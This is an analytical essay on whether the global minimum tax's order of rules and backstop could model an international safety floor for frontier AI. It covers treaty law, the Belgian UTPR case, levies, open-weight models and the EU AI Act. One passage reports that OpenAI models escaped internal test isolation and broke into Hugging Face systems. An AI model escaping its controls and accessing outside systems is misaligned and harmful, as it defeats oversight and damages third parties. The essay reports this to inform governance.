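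These figures are invented, and the United States could defeat the original formula by raising its threat to 10. Y would also need local companies large enough to pay the whole charge. But the example shows that a rule can strengthen or weaken the remaining enforcers' willingness to hold out as others leave.

Retaliation also hurts the home state. Section 899 would have made the United States less attractive to foreign investors. Because Congress withdrew it, nobody knows whether the other G7 countries would have held out. Fear of Section 899 was probably not their only motive for accepting the exemption. The United States already had its own minimum tax on foreign income, so they could present the exemption as recognition of a comparable system. A home state with no such tax would have had a weaker case. For a safety floor, the condition matters even more because the United States is also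 the home state of many frontier AI developers.

### Whether a country may tax a company for its affiliate's profit

The legality of American retaliation depends partly on the legality of the backstop. A state may normally take countermeasures only against a breach of international law, and they must be proportionate and aim to secure compliance. Narotzki (2025), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, discusses a paper that applies this test to section 899 and to sections 891 and 896 of the US tax code. The paper assumes that the backstop is a breach, which is the point in dispute.

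In the running example, X charges a local company 5.7 because Z has taxed a sister company too little. The company in X doesn't own the subsidiary in Z and may never have dealt with it. Jefferson VanderWolk, a tax lawyer at Squire Patton Boggs, objects mainly to this missing connection. In *The UTPR* (2022), he asks whether a country violates accepted principles of international taxation when it taxes a company because of a sister company's low taxes elsewhere.

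The treaty objection rests on a rule in most tax treaties. A country may tax the business profits of a company from the other country only if the company has a permanent establishment, such as a branch, on its territory, and then only the profits attributable to that establishment. The subsidiary in Z has no such establishment in X. Critics argue that if X has a treaty with Z, X is taxing profit it promised not to tax.

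Defenders reply that X taxes only its own company. Martínez (2026), in *The Challenge of the Undertaxed Profits Rule (UTPR)*, attributes this position mainly to the tax scholars Allison Christians, Stephen Shay and Takato Masuda. As Martínez explains the argument, the taxpayer is a resident of X, and Z's low-taxed profit is used only to calculate the charge. Reuven Avi-Yonah, another defender, argues that treaties don't generally limit how a country taxes its own residents. VanderWolk, in *The UTPR, Treaties, and CFC Rules*, doubts that such a broad statement is consistent with the treaty rule on business profits.

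The defence is weaker if the group operates in X through a branch of a foreign company. X then has no resident company to tax, and the treaty expressly allows it to tax only the branch's own profit. Martínez considers this the most vulnerable point. The methods of allocation also conflict, because treaties attribute profit to a branch according to its functions, assets and risks, whereas the backstop divides the top-up tax among countries according to the group's employees and tangible assets. Critics think governments should have amended their treaties first.

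Treaties also forbid some kinds of discrimination against foreign-owned companies. The extra charge may look discriminatory if the right comparison is between a foreign-owned company in X and a domestically owned one. Christians and Shay instead compare companies whose groups all have low-taxed profit that no other country has topped up. On that comparison, X treats the companies alike.

Martínez regards the backstop as defensible tax policy but thinks that adopting it without amending treaties seriously strains them. The answer will vary by country because some treaties expressly preserve a country's right to tax its own residents, and some national courts put treaties above later statutes while others don't. X might therefore win a case against one group and lose a similar case against another.

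The second objection comes from customary international law, which arises from the general and consistent practice of states. Avi-Yonah argues that this law changes as practice does. VanderWolk (2022), in *The UTPR Is Far From Becoming Part of Customary International Tax Law*, agrees but replies that too few countries had put the rule into practice. No country was applying it then, but Koch and colleagues count 33 that had it in force in 2026. Two thirds of them are EU members that acted under one directive, and the adopting countries have since agreed to exempt groups from the United States, the largest home state. State practice has grown since 2022, but it is still not obviously general.

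Christians and Tarcísio Diniz Magalhães defend the backstop in "Undertaxed Profits and the Use-It-or-Lose-It Principle", an article they discussed in CPA Academy's *Defending the Undertaxed Profits Rule*. Under this principle, a country with the first claim to tax a profit cannot reserve that profit by leaving it untaxed. The rule order fits this principle, since Z and U can both collect before X and Y do. This is a good answer to any complaint from Z about lost revenue, but a weaker one to VanderWolk's question about what connects X to the profit.

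### The Belgian case

By July 2026 Martínez had found only one court case that directly challenged the backstop. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, a Wyoming non-profit, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul parts of the Belgian minimum tax law, according to FRA's *Belgium / Belgian Constitutional Court / Arrêt n° 104/2025* (2025). The case began in July 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *US Business Challenge to Global Tax Sent to EU High Court* (2025) lists four other American business groups, from Arkansas, California, Kansas and Kentucky, among the claimants.

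On 17 July 2025 the Belgian court found that the EU directive dictated how Belgium calculated and allocated the tax. It had no power to rule on the directive's validity, so it referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. The question, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)* (2025), is whether the directive infringes fundamental rights, such as the right to property and equal treatment, the EU's freedoms of establishment and services, or the principles of legal certainty and fiscal territoriality. It doesn't cover tax treaties, so the ruling may leave that dispute unresolved.

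The referral stresses that the directive takes no account of a local company's ability to pay. Suppose the company in X has revenue of 38 and costs of 30. Its profit is 8, and at a 25% rate it normally pays 2 in tax. To collect another 5.7, X disallows 22.8 of the costs. The company then pays 7.7 in total and keeps 0.3, even if it never receives the profit from Z. The group could send it money, but the directive doesn't require that.

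A group of law professors defended the backstop in a brief of 19 November 2025, which RegFollower summarised. They argue that the claimants suffer no direct harm, because neither the directive nor the national laws apply to companies outside the EU. They also consider the rule a proportionate way to prevent profit shifting and a race to the bottom. They add that countries have long accepted other taxes with effects abroad, including controlled foreign company rules. That precedent only partly supports the backstop, because those rules tax a parent on the profits of a subsidiary it controls, while the company in X controls nothing in Z.

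By late March 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled and its advocate general had not published an opinion, according to the Belgian Constitutional Court's list of referrals. In *Belgian Constitutional Court asks preliminary questions to CJEU on validity of UTPR*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff expected a decision by the end of 2026. The backstop remains in force until then.

The US exemption might end the case without a ruling on the backstop. The Belgian court admitted the claim because the backstop could harm US groups with companies in Belgium. Wolters Kluwer's *The reference for a preliminary ruling on the compatibility of the UTPR* points out that the Court of Justice can refuse to answer a hypothetical question, and that a retroactive exemption could make this one hypothetical. But the exemption begins only in 2026, and US groups remained subject to the backstop for 2025, so the dispute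 over that year does not seem hypothetical.

If the Court finds the provisions invalid, the effect will depend on its reasons. National courts would have to set aside their countries' backstop laws if those laws conflicted with the EU's treaties or its Charter of Fundamental Rights. If the only conflict were with customary international law, the consequences would depend on each country's legal system. A ruling based on the treaties or Charter could remove the backstop from all 22 EU members that have it, about two thirds of the countries with the rule. The EU could then no longer provide the critical mass that Devereux and colleagues thought it might supply alone.

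## How the order of rules would translate to frontier AI safety

A safety floor modelled on the minimum tax would give the state where a developer builds its models the first chance to require safeguards. If that state did nothing, the state where the developer's parent company is based could act. If that state did nothing either, the states where people use the models could act. No published proposal seems to apply this whole sequence to AI, though several resemble parts of it, so the translation is an inference from the tax rules.

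### Three tax rules become two

| Tax rule | Who acts in tax | Who would act on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | Country where the group books the profit | State where the developer builds the model |
| Income inclusion rule | Parent company's country | State of the company that controls the developer |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group has companies | Deployment-market states |

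Most frontier AI developers build their models in the state where the controlling company has its headquarters, so one home state takes the place of both Z and U in the tax example. The order of rules then has two steps. The home state acts first, and the deployment-market states act if it doesn't.

A separate rule for the controlling company's state would still matter for foreign subsidiaries and data centres. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. If the United Kingdom required no safeguards, the United States could make Alphabet apply them to its subsidiary. The same rule would stop a developer from avoiding its home state's requirements by training a model in a rented data centre abroad.

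It may also be unclear where a developer builds a model, because the researchers, the chips and the model's legal owner can be in three different states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests separate licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. Three states could then each claim the first turn for the same model. A test based on the location of a company's headquarters would be simpler, but companies can move their headquarters.

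For AI, the backstop would need a different connection between the country and the company. In tax, X can collect only from a business on its territory, and the formula ignores sales. An AI developer may have millions of users in a country and no office there. Garbarino's *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation* describes the same difficulty with online platforms, which can serve a market without any physical presence.

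A deployment-market state would therefore have to act on the sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, which taxes value where people use AI rather than where companies host it. They want to protect government revenue, but a safety rule could apply to the same transaction.

This connection is stronger than the one behind the tax backstop. VanderWolk asks what links X to the profit of a sister company in Z, whereas a state that regulates a product sold to its own residents has an obvious connection to it. That connection is weaker if the danger arises before any sale, for example if someone steals the model from the developer's computers.

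Garbarino comes close to a general argument for putting the home state first. In Garbarino's "global minimum moderation", the home states of the big platforms would agree on minimum standards for moderating content and recognise each other's rules. Garbarino considers home-state regulation a dominant strategy in tax, the best choice whatever other states do, but the evidence doesn't support this. The United States acted alone in taxing its companies' foreign income from 2017, and Cui argues that most parent countries lose by adopting the income inclusion rule. Home states may therefore need the pressure of a backstop, which Garbarino's proposal for platforms lacks.

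Garbarino also concedes that, while a tax matter is settled once the home state has collected the tax, national policies on content moderation can overlap. States could likewise read the same evaluation of an AI model and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

### What a legal text would need

Suppose a developer in state H sells its models in three other states, M1, M2 and M3. The missing safeguard is an evaluation by outside experts before each release. The table sets out what M1, M2 and M3 would have to agree on.

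| Element | Minimum tax | Safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Effective rate below 15%, with top-up tax still uncollected | H has no qualifying rule or doesn't enforce it |
| Common test | Model Rules and Commentary | Agreed standard for an outside evaluation |
| Recognition rule | Credit for qualified taxes; side-by-side arrangement | M1, M2 and M3 accept an evaluation under H's rule |
| Division among enforcing states | Shares of the money, by employees and tangible assets | One state examines the model for all three |
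| Consequence | Higher tax on the group's local companies | No sale until the evaluation takes place |

Tax authorities can calculate the trigger from a group's accounts, but establishing that H fails to enforce its own law is harder. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, offers one approach. It assesses whether countries have the right laws and whether their authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but caution that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to judge. A trigger tied to each release would avoid a general verdict on H. M1 could act if the developer released a model without an evaluation, whatever H's statute required.

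The common test would have to specify a procedure, because safety has no equivalent of the effective tax rate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that rewording test questions can significantly change a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

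M1 could still check whether the evaluators were independent, how much access they had and whether a regulator could delay the release. The power to delay matters because without it, H could require an evaluation but let the developer release the model whatever the result. Such a law would resemble a top-up tax that the government refunds, which the tax rules forbid.

The states would also have to agree on which models to cover. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations in training, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. The states would need to revise any threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

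Dividing evaluation work differs from dividing tax revenue because each country wants a share of the revenue, while an evaluation takes up the examining state's staff and delays the developer. With twenty deployment-market states, a developer could face twenty examinations of the same model. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs systems for testing electrical products, doesn't allow participating jurisdictions to duplicate tests. M1, M2 and M3 could adopt a similar rule and appoint one lead examiner, perhaps the state with the most sales or the best-equipped institute. The developer could pay a fee for the work.

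Each state could still decide whether to admit the model. Aviation also combines common audits with national decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states oversee their airlines and airports, but it doesn't ban flights. In 2015 the United Kingdom decided on its own to stop flights to Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

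### What the recognition rule decides

Under a recognition rule, one state accepts another's regulation as sufficient and doesn't apply its own. The minimum tax contains two kinds. Under the first, countries subtract the exact amount of each other's qualified top-up taxes. The second, the side-by-side arrangement, recognises the American tax system as a whole. The FACT Coalition, an American alliance that campaigns for corporate transparency, points out that this exemption matters only as long as the United States taxes its companies too little, because the backstop would have nothing to collect if it taxed them enough.

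When H has already required an evaluation, M1 has no amount to subtract as it would with a tax, so recognition in AI safety could easily become all or nothing. If M1 recognised H's whole system and H's regulator then approved a model after a careless evaluation, M1 would have given up its right to object.

Under a narrower rule, M1 would recognise one evaluation of one model. It would read the report from H and admit the model if the report met the common test. Similarly, Trager and colleagues note that China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. Checking each report would take M1 more work than trusting H, but much less than repeating the evaluation.

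Developers have reason to want recognition too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that don't know which of many overlapping standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. The paper supports certification as a way to connect the different systems, and consistent rules so that companies can't shop around for a convenient regulator. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2026) combines mutual recognition with periodic reviews of safety standards. Recognition that expired unless H passed such a review would protect M1 if H later weakened its law.

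Governments would also have to settle who decides whether H qualifies. If each state decides alone, H can put pressure on them one at a time. A joint decision gives small states more protection, but pressure can still work, as it did in the tax negotiations when governments accepted the American exemption under threat of retaliation.

Werfel (2025), in *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics*, draws a different lesson from those negotiations. Werfel, who headed the US tax authority from 2023 to 2025, argues that the United States lost influence by stepping back from the tax talks, and expects American companies to end up following standards written elsewhere if it does the same with AI. But the G7 had agreed to exempt US groups about two months before the article appeared. This suggests that a powerful home state could stay outside a safety floor and still win recognition for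 its own system.

### Who evaluates the model if H does not

Suppose a new model earns the developer $50 million in M1, $30 million in M2 and $20 million in M3, and each evaluation costs the developer $40 million, mostly through delay. These figures are invented.

| Who requires an evaluation | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| H, with recognition by M1, M2 and M3 | Pays for one evaluation and sells everywhere |
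| M1, M2 and M3, which share one evaluation | Pays 40 to keep 100 and sells everywhere |
| M1, M2 and M3, each with its own evaluation | Pays 40 to keep 50 in M1 and leaves M2 and M3 |
| M1 only | Pays 40 to keep 50 in M1 and also sells in M2 and M3 |
| Nobody | Sells everywhere without an evaluation |

If H requires the evaluation, the developer can't release the model without it, and the other three states only have to check the result. If H doesn't, a shared requirement in M1, M2 and M3 has the same effect. Separate requirements work badly because the developer doesn't release the model in M2 and M3, where another evaluation would cost more than the developer would earn, even though the model has already passed one in M1.

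When only M1 acts, the developer still complies. If it sells the same model everywhere, M2 and M3 get an evaluated product without passing a law. The tax formula gives countries a stronger reason to join, because Y loses $3.8 million to X if it stays out. M2 and M3 lose nothing by staying out, so each may leave regulation to M1.

If the evaluation costs $60 million instead of $40 million, the developer would leave M1 rather than pay, and would keep selling the unevaluated model in M2 and M3. X can normally collect Y's share of the tax, but M1 can't withhold M2's market, so its threat weakens with each state that doesn't take part. If M2 joined M1, the developer would stand to lose $80 million and would pay for the evaluation.

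The backstop is also meant to give H a reason to act first. Unlike a low-tax country, H has no revenue to lose to M1, but it may want to keep foreign examiners away from its developer's methods. Some evaluations require access to a model's internal workings, and Trager and colleagues think international inspection of the most advanced companies would probably spread their techniques. H could avoid that by requiring an evaluation under its own regulator.

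H could also forbid the developer from giving foreign examiners that access. In tax, X can make a local company file the group's return, but M1 has no equivalent option if the developer keeps the model in H. Even if the developer were willing to cooperate, M1 would have to accept a shallower evaluation or do without the model.

### A proposal to certify states

Trager and colleagues made the closest published proposal to a backstop for AI safety. They propose an International AI Organization to certify states whose regulation of civilian AI meets minimum standards and whose authorities can enforce it. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states. A government without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would impose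 any penalties itself.

As with the minimum tax, each state would act through its own law, so no treaty would have to give the organisation enforcement powers. The order is also similar, though the sanctions are quite different. H regulates its developers first, and M1, M2 and M3 act only if H lacks certification.

| | Minimum tax | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What other states assess | The group's effective rate in each country and the taxes already charged | The home state's regulation |
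| Company that meets the standard without a rule at home | Owes no top-up tax | Still loses access |
| Penalty | The missing tax | Loss of the market, and possibly of chips |
| Reason to enforce | Revenue | In the stronger version, keeping one's own certification |

If H is uncertified, M1 turns the developer away even if the developer has voluntarily paid for an outside evaluation. All of H's developers then have a reason to lobby H for better regulation, but none can gain access by improving its own safeguards. Trager and colleagues mention monitoring individual companies as an optional condition of trade, but warn that it would be controversial and could make certification less attractive.

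The import ban also extends beyond the developer's own sales. M1 would have to refuse a car from M2 if the manufacturer had designed it with a model from H. This puts more pressure on H than banning the model alone, but M1 would need to trace software use through whole supply chains. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

An import ban earns M1 nothing and deprives its residents of a product, so it fails the condition that enforcement must benefit the state that enforces. To fix this, the proposal includes a stronger version in which a state can be certified only if its own law contains the trade restrictions. M1 would then risk losing its own access to chips and export markets if it admitted uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the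 rules. By contrast, the minimum tax lets countries adopt the income inclusion rule without the backstop.

The stronger version has precedents in shipping, but it would take more political will to launch. Trager and colleagues also accept that one key state's exit could lead others to leave. If M1 left, M2 would have to stop importing AI products from M1 as well as from H, so each departure would make staying harder for the remaining members. They might prefer to certify a powerful state despite its weak rules, much as governments chose to exempt US groups from the backstop.

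The proposed governance could add to that risk. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a greater say, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for leading nuclear states. This might make the leading AI states more willing to join, but they would help judge their own regulation.

World trade law would affect how M1 writes its ban. Trager and colleagues believe that the exceptions for safety and national security would, at first sight, allow such restrictions, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. M1 would struggle to defend a ban on unevaluated models from H if it let its own developers skip the evaluation. International standards would strengthen its case because the agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on them.

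In a 2025 review of proposals made since 2023, including this one, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with more direct powers. Developers that train models above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would come earlier than an import ban, which takes effect only when the developer tries to sell. But the network would need H's cooperation to stop training there, while M1 can refuse to admit a model under its own law.

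## Why a missing safeguard is harder to make up than a missing tax

When X collects $5.7 million under the tax backstop, it gains revenue and replaces the tax that Z chose not to charge. A state that enforces a safety floor has to spend money, and turning a model away doesn't undo harm that has already happened elsewhere. This puts in doubt two of the conditions for a self-enforcing minimum: gain (enforcement benefits the state that does it) and cancellation (enforcement removes the advantage a company gets from a lax state).

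### The free-rider problem among enforcing states

Suppose again that a developer in H sells its model in M1, M2 and M3, and that H requires no outside evaluation. An evaluation would reveal a fault, which the developer would fix for all its users. The fix would prevent expected harm of €60 million in M1, €30 million in M2 and €10 million in M3. The states that require the evaluation share €40 million in costs, partly for examiners and partly because their residents get the model later. The table uses these invented figures to show each state's benefit minus its costs, in millions of euros.

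| Who requires the evaluation | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M1 only | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| M2 only | 60 | −10 | 10 |
| All three, sharing the cost in proportion to their benefit | 36 | 18 | 6 |

M1 gains enough to act alone, but M2 then has no reason to help, because it gets 30 by staying out and only 18 by paying its share of the cost. M2 is free riding, which means it enjoys a benefit that another state pays for. In tax, by contrast, countries have a reason to take part, because a country that stays out forfeits its share of the revenue.

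If the evaluation costs €70 million, M1 would lose €10 million by acting alone, so it needs partners. If all three states shared the cost in proportion to their benefit, M1 would gain €18 million, M2 €9 million and M3 €3 million. But M3 would do better to leave. M1 and M2 would still gain from funding the evaluation themselves, and M3 would get its full €10 million benefit without paying. With twenty states instead of three, most would be in M3's position, and the group could shrink until the remaining members no longer found the evaluation worth paying for.

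The tax backstop has a milder form of this problem, because X and Y collect almost nothing once U and Z comply, whereas AI safety has the problem from the start.

Delay may be a greater burden than paying the examiners. If M1 holds a model back for three months while M2 and M3 admit it, companies in M1 have to compete without it. They will complain to their government, while the people the delay protected may never know that it did.

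Many states would also have to build expertise before they could examine a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. The same is true for governing open-source models and for sharing incident reports. The comparison relies on public information, so some governments may be better prepared than it suggests.

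The staff cost need not be large. A small team at METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A large state could easily afford such a team, and several small states could share one. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a foreign regulator can't count on an invitation.

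Free riding matters less when most of the benefit stays in the country that adopts the rule. If M1 requires chatbots to give users in distress a local emergency number, M2 gains nothing from the rule, and M1 has no reason to wait for M2 to act.

### How large a levy would have to be

A levy on developers that lack a safeguard would give enforcing states revenue, as the top-up tax does, but setting its size is difficult. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer €200 million, and M1, M2 and M3 together charge €200 million for not having it. The developer pays the same either way, so it may choose the levy, especially if the safeguard would also slow its work.

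| Total levy, € million | Developer's cheaper choice | States collect | Safeguard in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Pay the levy | 150 | No |
| 200 | Either | 200 or 0 | Perhaps |
| 250 | Adopt the safeguard | 0 | Yes |

A missing tax can be made up by charging the same amount elsewhere, because the goal is payment. A group that owes 9.5 and pays 9.5 has met the minimum, whichever country receives the money. But if a developer pays €200 million instead of adopting a safeguard, everyone remains as exposed to the risk as before.

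The levy has to be higher still if the developer might escape detection. For a developer that looks only at expected cost, the condition is:

levy × chance of detection > cost of the safeguard

With a 50% chance of detection, the levy in this example must exceed €400 million. A state that can't easily inspect a developer abroad therefore needs a heavier penalty than the home state would. Even then, the developer will leave the enforcing markets unless it expects to lose more than €200 million by doing so.

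A levy that gets every developer to adopt the safeguard raises no revenue, so it doesn't solve the problem of gain. A levy too low to do that may create a conflict of interest. At €150 million, the three states earn a steady income from a developer that remains unsafe, and a finance ministry might be reluctant to raise the charge and lose the money. A small fee on every developer, with or without the safeguard, would be a better way to fund inspections, and governments could reserve the levy for developers that fail them. However, the fee would not compensate M1's residents for waiting, and M2 could still leave the work to M1.

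How the states divide the levy matters too. Suppose M1 charges 120, M2 charges 80 and M3 charges 50, for a total of 250. If M2 drops out, the total falls to 170, and the developer saves 30 by abandoning the safeguard and paying the levy. One remedy, based on the original tax formula, is to let M1 and M3 take over M2's share so that the total stays at 250. But M2 then has little reason to stay, because leaving loses it revenue only if the developer is actually paying the levy.

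States could instead set the levy at the harm they expect from the missing safeguard. If that harm is €600 million, the developer will adopt any safeguard that costs less, and otherwise the states receive compensation. This could suit a harm such as fraud, which governments can estimate from past cases and compensate with money. It is poorly suited to a rare catastrophe, because nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm and the developer may be unable to pay afterwards. For such risks, M1 would do better to refuse the model, even though a refusal raises no revenue.

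### Risks that arise before a model is sold

A country can still collect all of a missing tax later, as X does when it carries a shortfall forward. The payment removes the group's advantage from Z's low tax and brings in the missing money.

In AI safety, one of those effects can occur without the other. If M1 refuses a model, the developer loses the sales it hoped to make without the safeguard. But the refusal doesn't undo harm that has already occurred in training, during the company's own use of the model or after a theft, and M1 can't recall a stolen copy.

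Such harm has already reached an outside company. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, reported that in July 2026 its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did much of this, so no deployment-market state could have prevented that part by keeping the model off its market. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its commercial systems would have detected the activity as unsafe. A rule that covers only commercial products would therefore miss internal use, where the protection was weaker in this case.

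Developers also rely heavily on unreleased models in their own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was the main reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when the stronger internal models are included, so a government that examines models when they go on sale would learn of such a change late.

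*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make their own work about twelve times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The figure concerns researchers' labour, which is only one input to progress, so it doesn't contradict the estimate that models are improving twice as fast.

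Even the lower figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may reveal little about messier work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

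The evidence shows that important risks can arise well before a sale, though it does not show that a disaster is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". If that happened, it would happen inside a developer's own computers, most likely in H.

M1 can still make a sale depend on what the developer did beforehand. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it in research and offers it for sale in July. M1 could announce in advance that it will admit the model only if the developer has guarded it well since January and let outsiders check how staff used it. Drug regulators do something similar when they inspect foreign factories before admitting a medicine. The threat of refusal may change what the developer does in January. But if it doesn't, refusing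 the model in July can't make up for the safeguards that were missing in the months before, whereas a late tax payment still makes up the whole shortfall.

M1 would also need to know what happened in those six months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR at least saw it before the redaction, but an examiner from a foreign government may never see such evidence, since H could forbid access.

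### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run or adapt it without the developer's help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers it unlikely that any single jurisdiction can contain these models, and notes that users can remove the models' safeguards. M1 may ban the developer from doing business there, but there is no seller to exclude for the copies people have already downloaded.

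On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score of 337 about 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

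On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best internal ones.

If M1 secures strict safeguards on a new closed model, people may therefore be able to download a model of similar general ability three or four months later. Hospitals and software companies can use that time to prepare, but it is short compared with the time a government needs to pass a law.

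Two models with similar overall scores are not necessarily equally dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software attacks before publishing its weights. But a model can be dangerous without being the best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which another open-weight model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

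M1 keeps some control over how people use open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, far too large for an ordinary computer, so most users will need a company to run it on large servers. M1 can regulate such companies in its territory and hold businesses liable for harm from models they have modified. Someone determined to avoid these rules can rent servers abroad or use a smaller model at home.

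A strict ban could also hurt M1 more than it helps. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards providers that nobody monitors. Most countries can't train frontier models, and downloading one is among their few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies. Poorer states therefore have another reason to leave enforcement to others.

Any outside pressure has to come before the weights are published, because once people have copied them, even H can't get them back. Moonshot also sells access to its models through its own apps and a programming interface, so M1 could threaten to ban those sales if the company published weights without an agreed safeguard. That threat wouldn't affect a developer that sells nothing in M1. H can order any developer on its territory to delay publication.

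### When one market's condition protects everyone

M1 may still protect people beyond its borders if one version of a model costs the developer less than two. Suppose M1 requires a safeguard that makes the model less attractive to some customers, and the developer could earn another €30 million in M2 and M3 without it. If the safeguard is part of the model's training, a second version might cost €50 million to train, test and maintain, so the developer would sell the safer one everywhere. But if the safeguard is a filter that can be switched off by country for €1 million, the developer would switch it off in M2 and M3 and gain €29 million.

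The answer therefore depends on the safeguard.

| What M1 requires | Can the developer limit it to M1? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that refuses dangerous requests | Yes, by the user's location | People whom users in M1 might harm |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | M1, and other states if M1 shares them |
| An outside evaluation before release | Partly, by releasing the model elsewhere first | Everyone, if the developer fixes the model itself |
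| Training that removes a dangerous ability | Only with a second version | Everyone |
| Security of the model's weights | No, if the same weights serve every market | Everyone |
| Controls on unreleased models | Yes, unless M1's condition covers them | Everyone |

A filter required only in M1 protects people there less than it seems to, because a fraudster in M2 can use the unfiltered service to target them. M1 therefore needs M2 to require the filter too. Incident reports are useful to M1 without M2's help, but they don't prevent the first incident.

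The case for a single version is strongest for weight security. A thief needs only one copy, and the copy in a poorly guarded data centre in H is the same as the well-guarded one in M1. So the developer can't meet a serious security requirement by protecting the model in only one country. M1 would still have to verify the protection abroad, by inspecting data centres there or trusting someone who has.

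The next safeguard is training that removes a dangerous ability. Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro apply to everyone who downloads the published weights, wherever they live. Moonshot apparently made them without an order from a foreign government, so the example shows how far such a safeguard reaches but not that M1 could have compelled it. People who download the weights can also undo the changes by retraining the model, so the protection lasts longer in a closed model.

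The cost argument fails for unreleased models. A developer that keeps its strongest model for research already has two versions, and it can apply M1's safeguards only to the commercial one. To cover the research model, M1 would have to refuse all the company's products unless the company secures every model it holds, including those it never intends to sell. That is a far larger demand than a product standard, and a developer would accept it only to keep a market it could not do without.

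Other states have the least reason to help enforce the safeguards that spread best, because they benefit from them anyway. These safeguards may depend on a single state that gains enough to act alone, like M1 in the first example.

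## Laws that already bind AI developers based abroad

In the earlier examples, state M1 refuses a foreign model until the developer meets its conditions. The European Union already has a law much like this, and South Korea, China, California and New York have narrower ones. Any of these laws could form part of a backstop if it applies to developers abroad, requires a real safeguard and penalises those who ignore it. To fit into an order of rules, it would also have to exempt developers whose home state already requires the same safeguard.

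### Whom the EU AI Act reaches and what it requires

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based outside the EU and has no office or subsidiary there. The Act applies whether or not the company charges for the model, so it can also cover open-weight models.

The AI Act requires a developer with no office in the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before offering a model. The representative checks the technical documentation, keeps it for ten years and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Unlike the tax backstop, which relies on a local company that already exists, the Act makes the developer create a local contact.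 However, the representative's listed tasks don't include paying the developer's fines.

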